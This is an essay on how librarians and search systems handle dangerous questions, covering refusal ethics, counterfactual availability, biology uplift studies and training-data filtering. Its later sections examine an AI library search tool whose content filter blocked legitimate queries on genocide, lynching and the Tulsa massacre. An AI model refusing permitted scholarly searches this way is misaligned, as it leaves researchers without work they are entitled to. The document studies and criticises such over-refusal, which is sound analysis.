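*Dangerous Questions at the Reference Desk* (Lenker, 2008) approached the problem through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character rather than from rules or consequences. In Aristotle's version, a virtue lies between two vices. McMenemy gives the example of courage, between cowardice and excessive boldness. The right point between the vices depends on the circumstances. Anger is usually a fault, but it can be the proper response to an injustice.

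Lenker's article became assigned reading for library students, several of whom blogged about it. According to *Aristotle Works Reference* (2013), Lenker wants a librarian who hears a dangerous question to avoid both censoring, which deprives people of knowledge, and mindlessly handing over anything, like a robot. Each answer also shapes the librarian's character, so she should consider what sort of person she is becoming. If a reader wants books on growing marijuana, the virtuous librarian has no rule to look up. She would probably talk to the reader for a while and might offer something on the law along with the gardening manual.

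Another blog post, *Week 8* (2012), approves of Lenker's focus on the librarian rather than the reader. It describes other posts by people who were sure they could tell who wanted information for research and who meant to break the law. The supposed lawbreakers were always teenagers.

Other students were less impressed. *Ethics in the Library* (2013) objected that Lenker had put bombs and marijuana under one heading and then drawn no conclusions about either. *Reflection on Reading, 13 March 2014* (Kottenbrook, 2014) objected that Lenker calls a librarian "mindless" for supplying dangerous information without question, when somebody else might call the same librarian "dutiful". Kottenbrook would use "mindless" if the request were about explosives and "dutiful" if a girl wanted an abortion without her abusive father finding out. She thinks people choose the adjective by intuition, after they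 have decided what they approve of.

Lenker's defenders could reply that every approach needs judgement, since no rulebook defines Bunge's "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" either. But Bunge at least tells the librarian what to judge, which is how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what would be lost by refusing. Virtue ethics seems more useful for warning against bad habits than for deciding a hard case. It also fits poorly with the seventh principle of the Association's Code, because a librarian's character is hard to separate from her personal convictions. One reader of *Aristotle Works Reference* commented that people would get different service depending on who was at the desk, though the reader admitted that they already do.

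### Two readers at the desk

A reader might ask for a book on how house fires spread and say he wants to burn down his brother's home. Another might ask for the same book, mutter, avoid the librarian's eye and refuse to explain why he wants it.

Taken literally, Foskett's creed would have the librarian help the man who has announced his plan, which is alarming. Foskett wanted the librarian to be devoted "to whatever cause the reader has at the time of the enquiry", but he was presumably thinking of causes like socialism or Catholicism, so his speech is a poor guide to a case of arson. Bunge would permit a refusal, Hauptman would demand one, and the Code of Ethics leaves the choice to the librarian. LaRue's exception would apply if the man meant to do it tonight, but perhaps not if he were talking about some day. If bystanders share the blame for crimes they could prevent, refusing is too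 little, and the librarian should also warn somebody. Lenker's approach also weighs against fetching the book, since it is hard to think of a virtue that the librarian would express by doing so.

A librarian may learn of a plan like this only because she asked. Krista Cook, who entered library school in 2003, complains in Public Square Magazine's *Are Librarians Being Trained as the New Culture Warriors?* that her training was contradictory, because students learned to ask readers why they wanted information but also absorbed the idea that a reader's reasons were none of their business. In one class example, a reader asked for *Black Beauty*, which was out on loan. The librarian asked a few questions, learned that the reader only needed a character's name to settle a bet, and looked it up.

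Cook's article is a polemic based on one person's memory of one course. Taylor's librarians asked about purpose to improve the search, not to vet the reader, which shows that the two lessons can fit together. Still, a librarian who asks why will occasionally hear an answer she can't ignore. Cook tells of a man who used a library computer to write to someone that he intended to kill himself. The recipient contacted the library, and the staff, who hadn't guessed anything from his reading, called the police and helped to find him in time.

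Nearly everybody except Hauptman would tell the librarian to help the muttering man. Foskett and LaRue would say so on principle, and Bunge because oddness is grounds for at most a vague suspicion. Critics of neutrality have another reason to be wary of acting on suspicion, which is that it tends to fall on people who already feel unwelcome. Kathleen de la Peña McCook, who also spoke in 2018, recalled that her father used to drop her off at the public library but was afraid to go in because he hadn't finished high school. Hauptman tried to look questionable, and his criticism makes most sense if he thinks the librarians should have noticed.

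Some arithmetic shows why a statement counts for so much more than a manner. By Bayes' rule,

odds of bad intent after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among dangerous readers than among harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 people who ask for the book on fires means harm, and that dangerous readers are five times as likely to mutter. The muttering man is then dangerous with a probability of about one in 2,000. If dangerous readers are 5,000 times as likely to announce a plan to burn down a house, the probability for the man who does so is about one in three. He could still be joking or trying out a line for a novel, so even here a question or two would be worthwhile.

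Bunge's three considerations can go into a formula as well. If *p* is the probability of bad intent, *H* the harm that a refusal would prevent and *L* the loss to an innocent reader who goes without the book, a librarian who simply weighed the outcomes would refuse when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

To justify refusing the man with the plan, *H* needs to be only about twice *L*, but for the muttering man it has to be about 2,000 times *L*. A book on house fires might not reach that, but instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people might. Weighing *H* against *L* would therefore sometimes allow a refusal on slight suspicion, which Bunge rules out. His stricter rule is easier to defend if librarians are bad at estimating *p*, as the remark about teenagers suggests, or if *H* is small because the reader could get the same information elsewhere.

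### When nobody can ask

A retriever that sees only a line of text lacks the sympathy and close knowledge of readers that Foskett wanted in a librarian, though it may seem to fit his ideal of having no politics, no religion and no morals. *Aristotle Works Reference* defends personal judgement with a similar comparison, jokingly asking why libraries don't "just make programmed robo-librarians".

A search system can't meet Bunge's standard for refusing either, except in a narrow set of cases. Occasionally someone types a query that names a victim and asks for the means to hurt them. Blocking such queries would at least be based on something the person said, although some of the people typing them would be novelists. For any other query, the designer has to guess the intent of everyone who will ever use those words. Bunge and Hauptman both recommend Kant's test of asking whether one would act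 the same way in every similar case. Software passes the test mechanically, but it treats two cases as similar whenever the words match, so it couldn't distinguish the man who announced his plan from the man who muttered if they typed the same thing, as they might well do.

Hauptman's position would allow broader blocking, and it has some merit, since the designer of a search system has more time to think about dangerous topics than a librarian, who has a few minutes. But Hauptman blamed the librarians for failing to judge a man who was standing in front of them. A designer who blocks a topic never meets the reader and so has no chance to reconsider.

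The critics of neutrality are right that leaving a search system unfiltered is also a decision. Their argument is strongest for ranking, because only one document can be at the top of the page, just as only so many books fit on a shelf. Wenzler himself lists search algorithms among the places where librarians' values can skew what readers find. It doesn't follow that the system should refuse anyone, because it can easily rank documents without considering what the reader means to do with them.

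Bunge considers it paternalistic for a librarian to keep back facts that would help the reader take part in decisions about the search, and he thinks even a reader who is refused deserves honesty. He also wants libraries to publish any restrictions on the questions they will answer. A library that decides to withhold something would meet these duties much better by refusing openly under a published policy than by quietly dropping a document from the results. The American Library Association may have a related objection to tools that cut passages out of documents before summarising them, because its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, in a section amended in 2025, treats the deletion of any part of a library resource by the library or its agent as a violation.

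Virtue ethics is the hardest approach to apply to a program, because only the people who buy and configure it form their character through practice. *Beyond "If We Use It Wisely"* (Simons, 2025) discusses character ethics and the virtue of wisdom in connection with generative AI in libraries. The Association also leaves the judgement to staff in its *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, which its Council approved in June 2026, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). The guidance sets out values for library workers who must decide whether to "evaluate, use, limit, refuse, remove, or discontinue AI systems", where "refuse" means that the librarian refuses the software.

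A library's search tool can also run an ambiguous query as usual and offer the reader a conversation with a librarian, who can ask what the reader is trying to find out. Public search engines mostly lack this option.

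## How much does finding a document contribute to harm?

Law and medical librarians have long followed the rule that they supply sources but don't interpret them or give advice. A tenant facing eviction can expect a law librarian to find the state's housing code, but if he asks whether his landlord has broken it, she will probably suggest that he talk to a lawyer. The same rule might suit AI search, where the retriever supplies sources and the generator does something closer to advising.

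### Sources but not advice

In the 1991 journal issue that Hauptman edited, the law librarian Maria Protti says that writers had spent at least 75 years warning her profession not to give legal advice. The American Association of Law Libraries told its members not to engage in the unauthorised practice of law, or acting as a lawyer without a licence. According to SRLN's *Law Library Ethics*, a guide for people who help the public with legal research, this duty is still in the association's ethical principles, and each state defines unauthorised practice differently. Fox (2026), drawing on 40 years in law libraries, notes in *The Rules of Law* that staff can be wary even of helping someone fill out a form.

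One reason for the rule is competence. Readers assume that law library staff know the law, so they tend to believe whatever the staff tell them. Protti quotes a 1979 article by R. K. Mills, who added that a client can sue a lawyer for bad advice, but a reader who relies on a librarian's mistake has no remedy nearly as good. Lawyers also usually have more time to learn the facts of a case.

M. Sandra Wood's article in the same issue gives the medical version. She quotes a colleague's view that librarians should provide health information "without interpretation, without opinion or counseling", and without trying to influence what the reader decides. The librarian usually doesn't know the reader's diagnosis, and sometimes the reader doesn't either, so a reference interview can't reveal it. Wood treats librarians on a hospital's care team differently because they can see the patient's records.

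Librarians who only provide sources still risk liability. Wood describes two kinds of negligence, failing to consult the right source and consulting it but missing the answer, and a librarian can commit either without offering an opinion. Protti mentions that the military held the head librarian at a naval air station responsible after a plane crashed. The library had failed to update a maintenance manual that the plane's inspectors used. Still, Protti knew of no law librarian who had been sued for malpractice, and Wood wrote that no court had yet tested the liability of medical librarians.

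Protti thinks the rule rests on a false distinction. American legal materials are split among legislatures, courts and executive agencies, so a librarian who hands over a volume of statutes has already judged which branch of government controls the reader's problem. In 1989 a committee of the Virginia bar said that librarians without a law licence could retrieve and copy specific materials but could not do legal research. Protti calls this a "pretended schism" between two parts of the same job. She also points out that it benefits lawyers, who have a monopoly on interpretation. By one estimate from 1978, 90% of them served 10% of the population.

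These arguments all concern readers harmed by bad advice. Someone who wants to build a weapon does more harm if the advice is good, so the librarians' reasons don't directly apply to him. The distinction between supplying a document and explaining it may still be useful, because a chemist who explains why an experiment failed has usually contributed more than the librarian who lent the textbook.

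### When does a search engine start giving advice?

A retriever that returns a link when a user types a document's title does roughly what the Virginia committee allowed. For most other queries, it has to choose among documents. Ranking a housing statute above a court decision is the kind of choice Protti describes, although a search engine may make it by counting links and matching words.

A snippet, the short extract under a link, goes a little further because it picks out the sentence that seems to answer the question. It may also leave out an exception in the next sentence. An AI summary combines several sources, and if the tenant has typed in his circumstances, it may tell him how the law applies to them. Protti counts matching particular law to a set of facts as clear interpretation. With query fan-out, the system also decides which other questions to search for on the tenant's behalf.

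The way information is presented also matters. Wood cites evidence that people prefer an answer from a computer to the same answer from a reference librarian. She adds that they accept an empty result as proof that nothing exists, even when they have mistyped the query. People may therefore give more weight to a sentence in a box at the top of the results page than to the same sentence in a book a librarian showed them.

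Modern search systems therefore provide both sources and advice. For dangerous requests, it is more useful to ask how much work the system leaves to the user than which of the two it provides. Someone with a list of links still has to pick the right paper, understand it, spot its mistakes and adapt it to the equipment they have. A summary can do some of this work, which is a reason for stricter rules on summaries than on links. Removing the links may not prevent much harm, because the user may be able to find the same papers elsewhere.

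### Could the reader get it elsewhere?

Counterfactual availability is how easily a person refused in one place could get the same information elsewhere. It helps to determine *H*, the harm that a refusal would prevent. Roughly,

H = D × u × (1 − a)

where *D* is the damage a successful attack would do, *u* is how much the document raises the attacker's chance of success, and *a* is the chance that he gets an equivalent after being refused. If nine in ten refused attackers would find the document elsewhere, refusing prevents only a tenth of the harm it would prevent if the library had the only copy.

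The value of *a* also differs between people. Someone who has planned an attack for months will probably search in more places than a student with an essay due tomorrow, so a refusal could stop a larger share of students than of attackers. An impulsive person might give up sooner than either, and small obstacles seem to deter some searchers.

Two cases in a November 2001 Los Angeles Times article, *Rising Fears That What We Do Know Can Hurt Us*, show how much the other terms can vary. In 1989 an obsessed fan used public motor vehicle records to find out where the actress Rebecca Schaeffer lived, then shot her at her home. California quickly closed those records. The address was very useful to the killer, and he probably had few other ways to get it.

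The other case is John Phillips, who as a Princeton undergraduate in the 1970s used public sources to design a crude nuclear bomb. *D* is about as large as it can be here, but a design is of little use without nuclear material. Phillips told the newspaper that restricting information was "cosmetic" and that the government should concentrate on securing facilities and supplies. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan disagreed, and thought it was "nuts" for a scientific society to keep research on antibiotic-resistant anthrax on its website.

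### The disc that libraries had to destroy

The American government had just acted on a view like Caplan's. On 12 October 2001, the official in charge of distributing federal publications asked 335 libraries in writing to destroy a CD-ROM about the country's large public water supplies. The U.S. Geological Survey, which had published the disc two years earlier, had requested this a week before. The Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) explains that publications in these libraries remain federal property. It also reports that the office had distributed 230,019 titles since fiscal year 1995 and recalled only 20, most often because they contained errors or were out of date.

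Some librarians asked whether they could lock the disc away instead of destroying it, and officials refused. The Los Angeles Times reported that a clerk at Syracuse University broke the disc into pieces and kept one as proof. Julia Wallace, who ran the government publications library at the University of Minnesota, asked whether libraries should remove their road atlases too.

The Badger Herald (2002), a student newspaper, reported that Geological Survey spokesman Butch Kinerney said the data had a thousand legitimate uses but the agency didn't want to "offer it up on a silver platter". Kinerney also said that anyone who could prove a legitimate need could still get the data from the agency. The agency didn't claim that the data was secret. Kinerney's argument was therefore about how easy it should be to find, and he wanted strangers to have to ask for it and give a reason.

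This is a more sensible aim than trying to make the information disappear, but there is little evidence that it achieved anything. Officials admitted to the Los Angeles Times that there were very few examples of terrorists using public records to gather sensitive information. A year after the letter, the Associated Press (2002) reported that the government had not asked these libraries to withdraw anything else for security reasons. By then, librarians were more worried that agencies would stop putting things online.

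### RAND counts the useful maps

The Geological Survey was later a partner in a much more careful assessment, a 2004 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's analysts wanted to find out whether public geospatial information, meaning maps and other data tied to places, could help someone attack sites in the United States. One group imagined a range of attacks and listed what the attackers would need to know. Another searched more than 5,000 federal websites, found 465 programmes or offices that published geospatial information, and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive.

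The mapping experts initially thought that 493 of the 629 datasets (78%) looked relevant to an attacker. They then worked with colleagues who had studied attacks to rank each dataset for usefulness. No dataset received the top rank, for information an attacker needed to carry out the attack. Only 36 (5.7%) received the next rank, for information that could help but wasn't necessary.

The analysts then considered uniqueness, or whether an attacker could get the same information from a company, a local government, a hobbyist's website or a visit to the location. For example, a federal web page gave the position of an offshore oil platform, but the platform was also on nautical charts, since ships need to avoid it, and on a map published by the county. After this step, the analysts rated four datasets (0.6%) as medium significance and none as high.

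RAND's usefulness and uniqueness tests correspond closely to *u* and 1 − *a* in the formula above. Its third test compares the security gained by restricting a dataset with the loss to everyone else who uses it. People who live near a chemical plant, for instance, may want to know what is in it.

People who knew the data very well flagged 493 datasets when they judged them by whether they sounded sensitive, but only 36 after talking to people who had studied attacks. Anyone who designs a query block around a list of forbidden topics will probably make the same mistake of judging by how sensitive a topic sounds. The agencies that took data offline after September 11 seem to have made it too. RAND identified 39 withdrawn datasets, and 35 of them ranked as low or below.

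The other four were the ones of medium significance, so the agencies had at least identified those. But RAND's analysts couldn't open two of the four, because the agencies had put them behind passwords. The rankings were also one team's rough judgements, and the team warned that it couldn't rule out a benefit to attackers.

A more serious limitation today is that RAND left out new information that someone might create by combining sources. The study gives some reason to worry about this, because about 40% of the datasets with medium or low significance were tools that let a user search, compare or analyse sites, rather than plain collections of data. RAND thought people could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis. A search agent can now do that analysis for someone who wouldn't have known how, so a finding that each document is harmless by itself is less reassuring than it was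 in 2004.

RAND also distinguished between choosing a target and planning an attack. Information for choosing a target was abundant, so restricting any one source would do little. Detailed, current information about a site's layout and security, which an attacker would need for planning, was scarce, so RAND recommended looking more closely at any public source that had it. A search system could likewise reserve its strictest treatment for the few documents with no good substitute, though it would need experts to identify them.

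### Novices with a search engine

The term *u* is hard to estimate by reasoning alone, because people with the right document often still fail. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions on methods.

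The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet, including search engines and YouTube, with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

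This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that those models gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

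Both groups could search the web, so the trial measured what a model adds to search, not what search itself adds. The organisers gave no instructions, so participants would presumably have made almost no progress without the internet, which suggests that the web as a whole was very useful to them. But 71 of the 76 people who could use everything on the web except AI still failed, so any single document probably made little difference to most of them.

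The trial also bears on the librarians' rule, because the models could interpret sources and answer follow-up questions. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading about it. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't easily catch. On the DNA assembly task they often suggested the wrong materials, so although participants with models placed their first orders sooner, they ordered the right materials about as often as the other group.

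AI models have improved a great deal since then. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. MCNAIR's outside review of the September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes much the same position. Anthropic treats that model as a significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but concluded that it couldn't replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the version for general use has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks.

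These statements are a different kind of evidence from the trial and don't contradict it. A developer may treat a model as dangerous because it can't show that the model is safe. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, saying it "could not rule out" significant help to people with a basic scientific education. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial, where completion rates didn't rise. The 2026 models may well help novices much more, but measuring how much more would take another trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

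### A model that never read the papers

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether. O'Brien and colleagues trained several fairly small language models from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version of this filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training. They then tested the models on questions about harmless biology related to biological threats.

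In the harder of two question formats, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, while their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models were much more resistant to this than models given safety training alone.

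But the filtered models could still use hazardous text when somebody gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract in front of them. The test was fairly easy, since the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract to hand. It shows that the models could read, but not that they could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

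Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. It stopped the models from answering even with the abstract supplied, but it failed, like every other defence the researchers tested, when they combined further training with the abstracts.

Filtering of this kind makes retrieval more important. When Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool found nothing, some Claude models answered from memory. A model that never learned the material can't do that and depends on what the retriever supplies, so a refusal at that point can keep the information out of the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is asking. The Geological Survey offered similar access to people who could show a legitimate need for its water data.

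There are two difficulties. The filtered models in the study are open-weight, so anyone can download them, modify them and connect them to any search tool. If one retriever refused a query, such a user would just switch to another. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a model can find hazardous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little.

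That second point is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so when the answer is spread over twenty papers or when a novice doesn't know the technical words to search for. A search agent can choose the words, read all twenty papers and put the pieces together, which is the kind of combination that RAND left out. A person could do the same in principle, but it would take much more effort.

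### Does it matter how easy the search is?

Kinerney assumed in the remark about the silver platter that how easy a document is to find matters, even when the document is already public. If it didn't, moving a document from the top of the results to the fourth page would change nothing. RAND took some account of effort by giving less weight to alternatives that required more analysis, but it didn't measure whether the effort stops anyone.

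An experiment could measure how much finding a document contributes to harm. Researchers could give volunteers a difficult but harmless laboratory task and a private copy of part of the web. Every copy would include the same good instructions, but they would be the first search result for one group, on the fourth page for another, and missing from the results but reachable through links on other pages for a third. If the groups did equally well, ranking dangerous documents lower would look pointless. If the third group did much worse than the first, ease of finding would matter even when the document was available to everyone.

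The task would have to be easier than the full sequence that Hong and colleagues used. If about 55% of people succeeded, as in the internet group on growing cells, a researcher would need roughly 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. If only 6% succeeded, detecting a fall by half would take about 750 people per group. Volunteers also give up more readily than someone with a grudge. The researchers could offer some of them a large bonus for succeeding and see whether the effect of burying a document shrinks as people try harder.

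Removals from real search engines could provide more evidence. Suppose a search engine sends a page 1,000 visits a month, then removes it, and monthly visits to copies on other sites rise by 900. Then *a* is about 0.9 for the page's visitors as a whole. But the 100 missing visitors might all be students, and visitor counts can't distinguish them from dangerous people.

Court records would be better evidence about dangerous people. They sometimes describe what an attacker searched for, and might show how many places he tried before he found it. But they mostly cover people who went ahead. Someone who gave up after one failed search is the clearest case where the ease of finding a document mattered, and he would probably never appear in court. Records of plots that people abandoned or police interrupted early would come closer to including him.

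## What happened when library search tools refused queries?

Libraries knew that officials at the Geological Survey had decided to withdraw the water-supply disc. In March 2025, an AI search tool for libraries began returning errors for searches about the Tulsa race massacre. No librarian had asked for this, and the company that sold the tool blamed a supplier it didn't name.

### Errors on Tulsa

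Ex Libris, a company owned by Clarivate, had just released the tool, Research Assistant, for its Summon library search service. It takes a question in ordinary language, finds five articles and writes a short overview of them. Within a week, people on a mailing list for Summon users reported that "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" produced an error message. Reference and systems librarians who tried the same words got no results either. Both phrases refer to a 1921 attack in which a white mob destroyed a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

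Jay Singley, who managed the circulation desk at a North Carolina school for science and mathematics, then tested other subjects in a trial version that students couldn't see. Singley followed the approach of Matthew Reidsma, who had looked for bias in library search algorithms years earlier. In March and April 2025, 13 more searches failed. Five were about genocide, including the Rwandan and Armenian genocides, three were about lynching and three were about COVID-19. The other two were "Gaza war" and "january 6".

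The user saw only the sentence "We couldn't generate an answer for your question." Ex Libris told librarians that the refusals were due to "safeguard policies enforced by our AI service provider", which the Summon application did not control. It advised them to rephrase their queries. For example, searching for "tulsa black wall street" would return material on the massacre.

The advice shows how little the block achieved. The tool still returned the articles to anyone who searched for the district's nickname, though a student who had just heard of the massacre might not know that nickname.

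Librarians asked Ex Libris who the provider was, what its policies were, which terms it blocked and whether libraries could choose their own settings. In July 2025, Singley wrote that the company had still not fully answered these questions.

### A filter for answers, placed before the search

Research Assistant can't search until a language model has handled the question, so a safety filter can block the search as well as the summary. According to Ex Libris, the tool first sends the question to an OpenAI model, which turns it into a Boolean query (search terms joined by words like AND and OR). The tool runs that query on Ex Libris' central index, reorders up to 30 of the results and picks five. It then sends their abstracts to the model, which writes the summary.

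Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, supplied the model and ran a content filter on it. The filter was built to stop a model from writing harmful text, but it also blocked searches. If it rejected a question, the model wrote no Boolean query and the tool had nothing to send to the index.

The filter may also have been triggered at other stages. Tay, in *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, examined the version of the tool for Primo, Summon's sister product. Its model seemed to write ten variants of the question and join them to the original with OR, and any variant could contain a harsher word than the user had typed. The abstracts could also trigger the filter, because articles about lynching describe violence. If that happened, the tool would already have found five articles and could show them without an overview. If the filter rejected the question itself,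 the tool could run the user's own words through the ordinary library search, which doesn't need a language model.

In July 2025, Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about academic search, gave the most influential account of the problem in a post called "The AI powered Library Search That Refused to Search". *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, another librarian's blog post, quotes his main argument. Tay first assumed that the language model was refusing the queries, but concluded that Azure's separate filter was responsible. He thought companies that fear embarrassment want a cautious filter, while a model's developer has a reason to limit refusals because users dislike a chatbot that refuses too much. Scholars often have to study the subjects that such a filter is meant to keep out of a chat, so in his view it "actively undermines" academic search.

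The same blog post reports no such refusals in AI tools from ProQuest, EBSCO and Scite.ai, and Microsoft's own Copilot Chat discussed all the controversial topics. These were one librarian's informal checks, but they suggest that the Tulsa errors came from how somebody had set up the filter, and that a library could get AI search without them.

### Clarivate changes the settings

According to Illinois Tech, an adjustment to the filter's settings had solved the problem by 8 September 2025. On 17 September, Clarivate wrote that its settings had suited its AI tools when the first ones launched in May 2024, but that the filters turned out to be over-sensitive as use grew. Presumably more people were running into the filter, since wider use can't have made it stricter. After the change, searches on genocide and civil rights history returned results, while "genuinely harmful queries", such as requests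 for instructions for building weapons, stayed blocked.

This seems inconsistent with Ex Libris' first reply, that its applications didn't control the filter. Both statements could be true, because Clarivate's academic AI tools share a central platform, which may have controlled the settings. But someone at the company was able to change the settings, and the librarians had wanted to know in the spring whether anyone could.

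Clarivate gave no figures for how many weapons queries the filter catches or how many scholarly queries it still blocks, though researchers have measured both missed and mistaken blocks for web filters. The company admits that the model-level filters can suppress legitimate topics, particularly in history, politics, medicine and the social sciences, which make up much of the work university libraries support.

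Even a perfectly accurate block on weapons queries in Research Assistant might not prevent much harm. The tool finds published scholarship, and as Illinois Tech pointed out about the earlier failures, the blocked sources stayed in the library catalogue. Anyone who thinks of using the ordinary search box is therefore very likely to find the same material. The block does deprive a would-be weapon-maker of the model's overview and its help with search terms, which might matter to a novice. Clarivate could withhold the overview and still list the articles, which would hinder a historian of chemical warfare much less than a full block.

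### Was it always the filter?

Some of the errors on Singley's list may have occurred because the queries were too short. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* sets a minimum of two words and ten characters for a query, and also requires enough context to process it. Users get the same message when a query doesn't meet these requirements as when the filter rejects it. "Lynching", "covid" and "COVID-19" are single words, "Gaza war" has eight characters and "january 6" has nine, so all five would fail the length requirement regardless of their topic.

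A later retest fits this explanation well. Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* records that on 24 September 2025, librarians there still got errors for "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" in the Primo tool. But "War in Gaza", "genocide in Palestine" and a question about how many people had died of COVID-19 all produced summaries. A filter would be unlikely to block "Gaza War" but allow "War in Gaza".

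The minimum comes from the Primo manual as it stood in June 2026. The Summon manual of November 2025 doesn't mention one, so the rule may not have applied when Singley ran the tests. The other ten failed searches, including both Tulsa phrases, were long enough to meet the minimum, and Ex Libris blamed the safeguards for the Tulsa failures. The filter was a real problem, but probably not all 15 failures should count as evidence of it. A search for a harmless word such as "knitting" would have helped to separate the effect of the filter from that of the minimum.

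Repeating each search would also have helped. When Tay entered the same question several times, the model wrote a different Boolean query about one time in five. If the filter also checks the model's queries, it could allow a question on one attempt and block it on another.

Singley also worried that tools like this suppress material about minorities in particular. The audit can't show whether they do, because it concentrated on subjects likely to be controversial, and Singley's list includes only the subjects that failed. In the Tulsa case, the words "riot" and "massacre" seem more likely than the subject to have triggered the refusal, since a search using a gentler name for the same event worked. But a crude filter for violent words would still do the most harm to searches about the history of people who have suffered a lot of violence, whatever its makers intended.

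Another of Singley's tests is harder to interpret. Searches for most of the directors of *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers, returned errors, and a search for one of them returned guesses about what the film was about. Singley wondered whether the filter caused these results or the index had little on the film. A gap in the index is plausible, because the tool leaves out newspapers, where most of the writing about a recent film appears.

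### The database that ignored "abortion"

In 2008, staff at Johns Hopkins University deliberately blocked a search word in POPLINE, a database on reproductive health with more than 360,000 items. They ran it for the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded it. American law forbids the agency to fund abortion advocacy. Early that year, USAID asked about two articles from a magazine issue that presented abortion as a human right.

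POPLINE's staff removed the two articles and five more from the same issue. *Database restricted "abortion" searches* (McKenna, 2008) reports that they then made "abortion" a stop word, a word like "the" that a search engine ignores. They didn't tell the managers of the university's public health school. USAID said it had not requested the removals or the block, and that it considered abortion statistics and material on abortion care entirely appropriate.

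The effect depended on what else the user typed. Gail Sorrough, director of medical library services at the University of California, San Francisco, explained in KPBS's *Magazine Led to Database's 'Abortion' Search Block* (2008) that anyone who searched for "abortion" alone would get nothing. But in a longer search that listed several alternative terms, the other terms still worked, so the user got a shorter list of results that looked normal.

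Sorrough's colleague Gloria Won noticed because she had run the same long search before. It found 1,684 references on 18 January but only 1,478 on 31 March, a fall of about 12%, when a growing database should have produced more. She asked why, and the database's administrator, Debra Dickson, replied the next day that her team had made all abortion terms stop words, adding, "As a federally funded project, we decided this was best for now." The correspondence is in Oliver (2008), *POPLINE*, a message to a mailing list for Ohio libraries.

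Dickson suggested searching for "Fertility Control, Postconception" or for unwanted pregnancy instead. Won and Sorrough objected that unwanted pregnancy is not a synonym for abortion, and the record counts support their objection. The block hid nearly 25,000 results, according to a count by Wired cited in Loyola University Chicago Libraries' *Wired* (2008). Dickson found 2,517 records that matched both abortion and unwanted pregnancy, so searching for unwanted pregnancy would have recovered about a tenth of the hidden results. "Fertility Control, Postconception" would have recovered most of them, because it was the database's own broader heading. But a nurse or a student would have had to know that heading, much as a student had to know about Black Wall Street in 2025.

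The block was also out of proportion to the complaint. It hid more than 3,500 records for each of the seven articles, which the staff had already removed. Perhaps they worried that the database contained other advocacy and wanted time to look for it, since Dickson described the block as temporary. Even so, a document filter would have let them hold back the doubtful articles while people could still find the statistics.

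Won and Sorrough asked POPLINE to post an explanation for all users on its website, and wrote to other medical librarians and the American Library Association. The news reached the press within days. On 4 April, Michael Klag, the dean of the public health school, learned about the block and ordered his staff to lift it. *Librarians' Outcry Returns "Abortion" to Federal Health Database* (American Libraries, 2008) puts this five days after Won's discovery.

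Klag called the block an overreaction. He wrote in Johns Hopkins Public Health's *Open Mike* that his decision had been easy, although it led to a congressional inquiry and one critic accused him of having "caved to the librarians".

The 2025 errors lasted much longer, from March until at least late July. The earlier case was probably resolved faster partly because Dickson told Won within a day what her own team had changed and roughly why, so critics knew whom to press, and one dean could reverse the decision. In 2025 the filter belonged to Microsoft, the settings to Clarivate and the error message to Ex Libris, and the librarians who complained couldn't change any of them.

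### Books that weren't in the catalogue

A librarian could discover POPLINE's block by comparing two searches. Readers at the British Museum, which was Britain's national library until 1973, could not discover its restrictions that way because the museum left certain books out of its public catalogue. In the nineteenth century, its librarians began locking erotica in a cupboard that became known as the Private Case. By 1913 the Case also held serious books about sex, including Edward Carpenter's *The Intermediate Sex*, which several other libraries listed openly.

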